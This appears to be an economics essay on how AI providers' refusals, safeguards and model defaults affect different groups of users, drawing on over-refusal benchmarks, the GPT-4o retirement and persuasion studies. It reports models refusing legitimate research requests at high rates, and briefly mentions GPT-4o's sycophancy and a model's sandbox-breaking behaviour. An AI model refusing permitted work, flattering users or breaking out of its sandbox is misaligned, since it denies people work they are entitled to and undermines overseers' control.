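On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). The underlying difficulty, he said in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, is that most users can keep fiction and reality apart "but a small percentage cannot".

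The people OpenAI wanted to protect were not misusing ChatGPT, and the harm fell mainly on them and their families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties sued in November over suicides and other mental health emergencies, according to PolitiFact. A person in crisis does not harm the novelist who wants a darker scene from ChatGPT. The novelist can't get the scene because OpenAI cannot reliably tell the two users apart and has chosen to be cautious with both.

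Altman's post said that OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases and would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that he later added that OpenAI would still treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. In the example's table, OpenAI planned to move from the second row to the third.

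OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In internal tests, its age prediction was wrong for about 10 per cent of users. But a perfect age check would not have removed the other obstacles: models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors saw little to gain. The presence of minors therefore does not fully account for the loss to adults who wanted the mode.

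OpenAI kept the age prediction system it had begun rolling out in January (The Independent, *ChatGPT will now predict your age*). Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a more protected version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The system uses signals such as the topics people discuss and when they use ChatGPT. It can classify someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth, according to a Chinese report on OpenAI's October help page (IT之家, *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式*, 2026). Adults misclassified as teenagers can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

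If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and an age-prediction system misjudges 10 per cent of each group, it would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the teenagers' version and 10 minors in the adult version. Half the people in the teenagers' version would be adults. If the trouble of proving one's age is valued at 5 dollars, the total cost would be 450 dollars for the misjudged adults, compared with 4,500 dollars if all 900 adults had to provide proof. Prediction costs less because most adults never have to prove their age, but it lets some minors into the adult version.

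### Biology questions and verified professionals

Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

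The blocking works through *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for protected topics in requests and answers. When a classifier flags something, a less capable Claude model answers instead. The biologist therefore still gets an answer, and loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers.

Anthropic explains that the classifiers cannot pick out only the dangerous requests, because some legitimate research involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. People with bad intentions can present their work as this kind of research. Anthropic therefore adds a *safety margin*, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are very probably harmless.

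Whether the blanket rule harmed biologists depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Biologists lost nothing compared with that delay, and everyone else gained a better model. But biologists did lose a good deal compared with having a more precise classifier, which Anthropic had by 7 August. In its tests, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, mostly on everyday questions about health and education.

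Professional research stayed blocked, and Anthropic chose to allow it for verified users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The restrictions on Fable have also continued to shrink. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

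OpenAI has taken much the same approach since February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for all users and a trial of verified access for people who defend computer systems. Verified users get fewer refusals on authorised work.

These checks burden some users far more than paying 5 dollars would. Individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme need a hardware key, a physical device for logging in, and can lose their access if they stop meeting the security requirements. In biology, OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but the program admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A capable biologist outside such an institution cannot pass this check, however much she is willing to pay, so the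 blanket rule still applies to her.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*. They measure it by giving a model requests that it should answer and counting the refusals, so the result depends heavily on which requests they pick. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model refused 32.9 per cent of legitimate requests about designing proteins.

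They wrote 47 sets of three research requests. Within each set the task was the same, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. A separate group of 15 requests asked openly for harmful results, so that any well-behaved model should refuse them. Some of the refusal rates were:

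| Model | Ordinary human protein | Most tightly controlled targets | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 per cent or less of the requests about ordinary proteins. A low rate is not an achievement by itself, because a model can reach it by refusing almost nothing, as Mistral Large 3 did. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.7 is more informative. Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most tightly controlled targets, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there, and almost all of its additional refusals were of requests about ordinary research.

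Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and very few ordinary ones. But the test included no disguised harmful requests, and the misuser Anthropic worries about most would disguise theirs. The stricter providers therefore might not have been able to refuse fewer legitimate requests without reducing safety. Anthropic also classes molecular design as a field with both beneficial and harmful uses, so it might not accept that all their refusals of ordinary requests were mistakes.

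An overall average can hide how unevenly a restriction affects users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right, because most people don't ask about biology. Applying Samuelson's condition would mean adding up each group's losses, and a small group may lose more in total than the overall rate suggests.

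### Who could avoid the cost most cheaply

Misusers prompt the rule that restricts other users, but the provider writes it. In the example, refusing everyone costs legitimate users $79,840 compared with a world without misusers. Given that misusers exist, $5,000 of that loss is unavoidable, because the check costs that much. The other $74,840 is lost because the provider refuses everyone instead of checking. When no check is possible, as may have been true of biology in June 2026, the misusers account for the whole loss.

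The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases a confectioner's machines disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next to them. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if either had been somewhere else. Coase wanted to know which harm was more serious. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later asked which party could avoid the cost most cheaply, and suggested that the law should usually place the cost on that party. (Who has the right to be left alone in the first place is a matter of entitlements.)

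Misusers could avoid the problem simply by behaving well, but the provider cannot rely on them to do so. The law already forbids poisoning, so the remaining misusers are people it has failed to deter. The provider can rely even less on a person in crisis. That leaves legitimate users, who can prove who they are; the provider, which can build better classifiers; and outsiders, who can sometimes protect themselves.

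Most adults can easily avoid the restrictions by taking a selfie, unless they mind giving a company an image of their face. A biologist outside a recognised institution may have no proof that OpenAI will accept, and the least burdensome remedy in that case is probably a more precise classifier. Anthropic's August update is good evidence for this, because it spared many people a fallback without requiring them to do anything.

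The provider may not choose the cheapest remedy, because its own gains and losses differ from everyone else's. Suppose it earns 4 dollars from each legitimate user it answers, and courts make it pay for all the harm. Checking everyone would bring in 3,992 dollars and cost 5,000, so it would refuse everyone, even though checking is worth 74,840 dollars overall. If it never had to pay for harm, it would answer everyone, and outsiders would lose 100,000 dollars. A provider that is liable for harm could make checking profitable by charging each user for the check, and people who gain 80 dollars from an answer would gladly pay.

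Liability for harmful answers therefore gives providers a reason to be careful, but not necessarily in the right way, because a family can sue over a death while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal ordinarily has no claim for the 80 dollars. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has named the lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. That doesn't prove that legal fears produced the 2025 restrictions, since concern for users would also have been a reason for them.

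Refused users can still leave, which costs the provider money. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. The threat of leaving works best for customers who have a good alternative. It also favours providers that refuse too little, because their users benefit from the answers while the harm falls on outsiders.

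In cybersecurity, outsiders may lose from refusals as well. A website's owner can't repair a flaw until someone finds it, and searching for flaws looks much the same whether the searcher means to repair them or exploit them. A rule that blocks both kinds of search leaves the flaw in place for an attacker with another tool. With Claude Opus 5, and later with Fable 5.1, Anthropic set restrictions by task rather than by user. Anyone may use either model to find flaws in source code, but Fable 5.1 still sends requests to write attacks that exploit those flaws to a less capable model.

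## One product for many tastes

A user can lose a default she likes simply because most other customers want something different, even when nobody misuses the model. A provider can afford only a few versions and needs enough users for each.

### Preference externalities

The economist Joel Waldfogel named this effect in *Preference Externalities* (1999). A *preference externality* is the effect of other buyers' tastes on which products a market supplies to you. In his example, someone in Fargo, North Dakota, wants Afghan food. A restaurant has *fixed costs*, such as rent, which stay the same however few customers come, so it will open only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too.

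The effect occurs only when fixed costs are large compared with the market and people's tastes differ. If a restaurant could break even on one customer, nobody's options would depend on other people's tastes. If everyone liked the same food, each new resident would only make it easier for the others to get it.

Waldfogel uses fruit to show how new customers can harm existing ones. Suppose a fruit seller needs 10 customers to cover its costs. A town has 5 people who eat only apples and 5 who prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so it can support an apple seller. Then 5 people who eat only bananas move in. A banana seller can now attract 10 customers, which leaves the apple seller with 5. The apple seller closes, and the people who eat only apples go without fruit.

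AI models meet both conditions. A provider has to test each version and keep some machines ready for it even if few people use it, and people disagree about how a chatbot should talk to them.

### Radio stations and newspapers

Waldfogel looked for the effect in 246 American radio markets in 1997. A radio station costs the same to run however many people listen, and black and white Americans listened to very different stations. Formats with mostly black audiences attracted 61 per cent of black listening but only about 3 per cent of white listening. (Waldfogel counts everyone who is not black as white.) He compared cities to see how stations and listening varied with the size of each group:

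| Additional residents | Stations aimed at white listeners | Stations aimed at black listeners | Share of white people listening | Share of black people listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million white | +4.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 points | No clear effect |
| 1 million black | −12.8 | +6.9 | No clear effect | +3 points |

Few cities have a million black residents, so it is more realistic to read the second row as 100,000 people and divide its figures by ten.

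Black and white listeners both listened more when their own group was larger. When the other group was larger, they had fewer stations, but the amount they listened did not measurably change. Losing a station mattered little to white listeners, because every market had at least seven aimed at them. Black listeners mostly missed a benefit, because even a very large white population brought them no more stations they liked. Other differences between cities may explain part of this, although Waldfogel controlled for region and how many people drove to work.

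Newspapers provide clearer evidence of harm. An American city typically has many radio stations but only one major daily paper, so the publisher has to choose whose tastes to serve. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports Waldfogel's finding that black people are less likely to buy the paper in cities with more white residents. The research compared sales in postcodes with different racial mixes across 269 metropolitan areas. In cities where a larger share of residents were black, papers also assigned more of their reporters to sport, entertainment and lifestyle and fewer to hard news, which suggests that publishers adjust the whole paper to the local population.

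A chatbot's default is more like the newspaper than the radio stations. Everybody gets the same default, and the provider may change it to suit new customers with different tastes. Those customers can therefore make existing ones worse off without driving any product out of the market.

### When a small group gets too little

A small group that gets fewer products is not necessarily treated unfairly, because a product made for it costs as much as any other but serves fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, suggest asking instead how many people one more product would reach.

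In their example, the majority group has 1,000 people and the minority group has 500, and people use only products made for their own group. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Each product costs 100 dollars to supply, each user pays 1 dollar, and products for the same group split that group's users equally.

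Firms then supply four products to the majority and one to the minority. The fourth majority product earns 117 dollars, but it adds only 31 users and takes the rest of its users from the other three. A second minority product would add about 62 users, but no firm supplies it because it would earn only 94 dollars. Replacing one majority product with one for the minority would serve more people at the same cost.

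Berry and colleagues turned such comparisons into *welfare weights*, which measure how much a planner would have to care about each group to choose the products the market supplies. They used 2005 listening data from 127 radio markets to estimate how many listeners another station of each kind would attract. They inferred a station's costs by assuming that existing stations covered their costs and that one more station would not. The implied weights were two to three times higher for white than for black listeners. In a separate set of 83 markets, the weights were 1.5 to 2 times higher for non-Hispanic than for Hispanic listeners.

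Part of the difference arises because advertisers paid about a quarter less per listener at stations aimed at minorities. When Berry and colleagues assumed the same price for every listener, the white weight was only about 1.6 to 2 times the black one, and there was little evidence of any difference for Hispanic listeners. This can happen even if station owners are unprejudiced and only pursue revenue, though prejudice could be one reason for the lower advertising prices.

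Even when all users pay the same flat subscription, the problem in the example remains. A provider may still earn more from a version that attracts a rival's users than from one for a smaller group that nobody serves.

### The customer closest to leaving

Even a provider with a single version has to decide whom it should suit. The economist Michael Spence pointed out in 1975 that a firm choosing the quality of its product looks to the *marginal customer*, the one closest to not buying, when it should look to the average one. If the provider changes a default *x* slightly and wants to keep the same *n* customers, it can raise the price only by what the change is worth to the marginal customer, *m*. It collects that amount from everybody, so it stops where

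n · vₘ′(x) = c′(x)

The left side of Samuelson's condition is the sum of all users' marginal values. The two conditions match only if the marginal customer's value equals the average.

When a contested default costs almost nothing to change, the provider's condition implies giving the marginal customer exactly what she wants. The three users in the earlier example would like the opposing side to get 50, 30 and 10 per cent of a political answer, and the best single default was 30. If the third user is about to leave and the other two would stay regardless, the provider will choose 10. The total loss, measured as the sum of squared distances from each user's ideal, then rises from 800 to 2,000.

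A loyal user therefore has less influence than one who is ready to leave, even if the default matters more to her.

### A version worth more than it costs

A provider can avoid this compromise by keeping a second version. Suppose that costs 60,000 dollars a month, and 1,300 users each value it at 50 dollars a month. Its total value is 65,000 dollars, so keeping it would bring a net gain of 5,000. But the provider can charge these users only 40 dollars each, perhaps because it sells a few standard plans and cannot price this version separately. The provider would take in 52,000 dollars and lose 8,000, so it drops the version.

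The provider needs 1,500 users to break even on the version, but the version is worth its cost with 1,200. If it has between 1,200 and 1,500 users, the provider will drop it even though it is worth keeping. If it has fewer than 1,200, the provider is right to drop it, however much the remaining users mind.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no advance notice, as Willison (2025) recounts in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

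Part of the purpose was to simplify the product. ChatGPT's long menu of models confused people, and many never moved off the default. Keeping old versions lengthens the menu and so burdens users who do not want those versions.

The protests worked quickly. On 8 August Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

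*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Many users also objected to losing the choice, which some said they had paid for.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, these were the most common (a post could give two):

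- trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 37 per cent
- the style and quality of its answers, 31 per cent
- users' rights and fair treatment, 29 per cent
- the lack of an equivalent alternative, 28 per cent

These posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. They show why some users minded, but not how many did or what they would have paid.

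On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had improved in personality and support for creative work and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people used. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

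The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who still had to select it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people. If 500,000 people had each paid an extra 2 dollars a month, OpenAI would have received a million dollars a month. It is not publicly known whether that would have covered the cost.

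OpenAI also kept running some versions of GPT-4o for developers, who use its models through an interface called the API. Wu notes that these did not include the latest version from ChatGPT, which OpenAI removed from the API on 17 February 2026. Developers will lose the remaining versions on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If OpenAI was paying to run the model anyway, the cost of machines probably doesn't fully explain why it removed the model from ChatGPT.

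OpenAI may also have retired GPT-4o for safety reasons. Besides the sycophancy of April 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it listed reduced "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If OpenAI would have retired GPT-4o for safety reasons however many people used it, then the model's admirers disagree with OpenAI, and other customers' tastes did not cause their loss. But the stated reasons suggest that usage mattered, since it came up both when Altman restored the model and when OpenAI retired it.

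### How far falling costs help

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the second version in the example would cost about 4,600 dollars a month after one year, and 116 users would be enough to pay for it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates, for different measures, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

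But these figures describe the cost of a level of performance, which falls largely because new, more efficient models replace old ones. People can now get GPT-4o's test scores very cheaply, but those who want GPT-4o itself need the old weights, which take as much computation per token to run as before. Only better chips and software for running models make that cheaper.

Some of this software is designed for rarely used models. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba, in which 83 per cent were active in fewer than a fifth of the hours. Giving each model its own machines would leave most of them idle. A provider can instead store the weights elsewhere and load them when a request arrives, so that several models take turns on the same chips, but the first user then has to wait for the model to load. Sharing is harder with the largest models. According to *ModelLess*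 (2026), a model split across several chips leaves no room on them for a second.

Chip scarcity also keeps the cost up, because a chip running an old model cannot run a new one at the same time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. OpenAI's *Model release notes* said that retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT would help the company serve its newer models better. Altman had earlier limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs". Testing an old model for safety and answering for its mistakes also take staff time, and the cost of that time does not fall 13-fold every year.

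Falling costs therefore help people whose taste a provider can satisfy with a setting or a cheap new model, such as those who want warmer answers. They do much less for people attached to one model. Some of GPT-4o's supporters have proposed another solution. In October 2026 one of them asked OpenAI to publish the weights under a suitable licence, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI would then no longer have to run the model, and whoever wanted it could pay to run it.

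A larger market also helps people with minority tastes, because it spreads fixed costs over more people. At ChatGPT's present size, more than a million people share a taste held by one user in a thousand. But growth can move the main product away from what its original customers want. Waldfogel's example is Hollywood, which began making more action films because they sell well abroad, and this disappointed Americans who preferred dialogue.

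### A pecuniary effect that can still be wasteful

Many economists would call the loss of a version pecuniary because it comes through what the market offers, but when fixed costs are large, the gains and losses may not cancel. When the provider in the example drops the second version, it saves 8,000 dollars a month. The users lose 13,000, the difference between what the version was worth to them and what they paid, so the net loss is 5,000 dollars a month.

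One person's choice can be enough to cause such a loss. The second version just breaks even with 1,500 users. If one of them switches to the main version and gains 2 dollars a month, the provider drops the second version, and the other 1,499 users lose 10 dollars each, or almost 15,000 dollars in total.

The effect is Pareto-relevant by Buchanan and Stubblebine's standard when between 1,200 and 1,500 users remain. With 1,300 users, each could pay another 7 dollars, which would more than cover the provider's loss and leave each user 3 dollars better off than without the version. The effect can reasonably be called an externality in that range. But the users who switched are hardly at fault, and charging them for leaving would be a poor remedy. The waste arises because the provider cannot collect what the version is worth, so better pricing would address it more directly.

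Below 1,200 users there is no waste to correct. Waldfogel agrees that it may be best for small groups to have fewer options. Fixed costs can also lead to too many products, because a new product can cover its costs by taking customers from the others. Berry and colleagues cite earlier work that found American radio had three times as many stations as would have been best for producing advertising. So a complaint about a dropped version is not evidence that the provider keeps too few.

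The people who lose a version may also benefit a good deal from the customers whose tastes prevailed. In the fruit example, the apple eaters would get their seller back if the people who eat only bananas left. But if everyone except GPT-4o's admirers had left ChatGPT, the admirers would probably have been worse off, because the other users' subscriptions help pay for training any model at all.

### Markets and votes

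Milton Friedman argued that markets let people avoid the conformity that politics imposes, because buyers can get what they want without winning a majority. Waldfogel replies that when fixed costs are large, buyers get what they want only if enough other people want it too, as in an election.

The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, grants that markets leave some minority tastes unserved but doubts that governments would do better. An entrepreneur who finds a way to cut fixed costs can profit from serving a small group, as cable television did with channels for history and fishing. Politicians have little reason to serve such a group unless it is rich or influential. The blog also blames the sameness of American radio on regulators, who kept small stations off the air for decades.

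Waldfogel's best counterexample is the public library. Bookshops open in rich, populous places, while local governments also provide libraries in less populous ones. Library provision also responds about equally to the sizes of the black and white populations.

The critics have the stronger argument about GPT-4o. If ChatGPT's users had voted in January 2026, each for the model they were using, GPT-4o would have lost by about a thousand to one. After its first removal, it had remained available to paying customers for six months. A vote on a general rule, such as one requiring several months' notice before any model is removed, might have gone differently. Most users did not care about GPT-4o, but any of them might one day prefer a model that few others use.

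## Effects on people through what users come to believe and write

A chatbot can harm people who have never used one and have no favourite version to lose, because they live under the laws that its users vote for and read what its users write. Ruth feared this kind of harm when she worried that misleading tax answers would produce a worse-informed electorate. The polarising recommendation system that Korinek and Balwit describe harms society in much the same way. Under the four-question test, this harm falls outside the model, so a private copy of the chatbot would not protect someone who doesn't use it.

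The complaint depends on four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence it needs | What researchers have so far |
|---|---|---|
| People meet the default while forming a view or writing | Surveys or records of use | Surveys, with differing results |
| It changes their views or prose, compared with what they would otherwise have used | Experiments that assign people to different defaults at random | Many short experiments, few of them on ordinary defaults |
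| They vote, publish or decide differently | Records of what people do | Petitions, donations and written texts, but not votes |
| Other people are worse off | A changed outcome, and a standard for calling it worse | Effects on readers; for elections and laws, only assumptions |

### Who asks chatbots about elections

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, which found that 21 per cent of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. For *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, and only 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of those, 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

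Some of the gap comes from the wording, because AP-NORC counted plans to use AI as well as actual use. Both polls may also miss people who read AI answers without asking for them. WTOP's *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (2025) raised this problem about an earlier survey, since Google puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

Chatbots may influence voters most when voters have little other information. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Popular chatbots generally won't recommend a candidate, so their influence comes from what they mention and how they frame it. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a journalist describes asking Claude about a campaign finance measure in California.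 Claude summarized it as giving candidates more funding choices. The journalist, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. Neither summary is plainly false, but they could easily lead to different votes.

### Models told to take a side

Most experiments on persuasion give the model a position to defend. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, participants played a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans'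 services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Two much larger studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 models argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people's agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

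Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short chats in the *Nature* study moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even before the 2024 US presidential election.

A provider can change how persuasive a model is without meaning to. In the *Science* study, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points when compared directly, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial phase. That is slightly more than the gain the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

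Users can resist a bias if they are warned about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. It was less persuasive with people who had first read that it was biased against their party. Fisher's participants got no such warning, and those who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as the others.

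All of these models had instructions to persuade or to favour one side. A model acting on its defaults has no such instructions, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on the effect of one conversation than to an estimate of the effect of ordinary use.

### Conversations in which nobody asks for persuasion

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models for about ten minutes. Three-quarters used the model as a discussion partner on policy proposals about subjects such as taxes, energy and voting rules. The rest talked about travel. Of those who discussed policy, 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on US politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is the normal variation when people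 answer the same question twice.

The six models hardly differed in their effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, and that difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants noticed differences in style, and rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

Even a plain factual summary can affect readers' opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared GPT-4o's accounts of two historical events with Wikipedia's. The study covered a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, and had 1,912 participants, according to the press release *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026). Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that accurate answers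 changed opinions although nobody had asked the model to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who consult chatbots often, which is a plausible conjecture about long-term use.

By contrast, people barely changed their minds in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), in which 266 people discussed controversial topics, most of them in a debate with an opinionated chatbot. The chatbot moved towards their positions instead. A debate may make people defend their views more firmly, which would explain part of the difference from *DeliberationBench*. But if chatbots usually move towards their users' positions like this, the same default will encourage liberals and conservatives in their opposing views, and much of its effect on an election will cancel out.

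### Compared with what?

A change of mind is not in itself a harm. A chatbot's effect on a user's views also depends on what the user would otherwise have read. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot makes a voter 3 points more favourable to a ballot measure than she would have been with no information. If she would otherwise have read a newspaper that moved her 2 points the same way, the chatbot is responsible for 1 point. If the newspaper would have moved her 5 points, the chatbot left her 2 points less favourable than she would have been.

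The persuasion studies mostly compare people who had a conversation about the subject with people who had none. That is the right comparison for an obscure local race, where the voter might otherwise have learned nothing, but it overstates the effect when the voter would have found another source. For a complaint about a default, the most useful comparison is with the default the complainant wants instead, because the provider could make that change.

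A neutral model does not provide a natural baseline either. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot used by Fisher and colleagues moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no further effect. A critic could call this a hidden bias in the neutral model, while a defender could reply that people had simply learned what the policies were. The experiment can't determine which is right.

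Hewitt and colleagues propose *deliberative polls* as a standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. The organisers measure opinion before and after. To accept this standard, people need to agree only that the process is fair, not on where opinion should end up. On the 65 proposals that both groups considered, the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The control group's changes showed no such pattern.

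This is decent evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly mislead people about these policies, but their effects did not fully match those of deliberation. Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the chatbot conversations did not. The results of a deliberative poll also depend on who chooses the reading material, and a chatbot that informed people better than the poll would score badly because its results differed.

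Even with an agreed baseline, a complaint about a chatbot needs to rest on more than its influence, because newspapers and friends persuade people too. If a neighbour talks ten people into voting for a tax that Ruth has to pay, nobody compensates her. Buchanan and Tullock would call her loss an external cost, but most of us would consider it a normal part of politics. Researchers can check for inaccuracy, as with the tax answers, but most disputes over defaults are about one-sided selections of true facts, which are much harder to judge.

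### What readers receive

Chatbots also affect people who read what users write. This effect reaches third parties more directly, and researchers have measured more of it.

Writing with an AI assistant may change the writer's own views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Some of them had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, and the researchers had biased its suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that writers who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant found its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

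*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant suggested. This study also used an opinionated assistant, so it shows how a biased default could influence users, not that any current default does.

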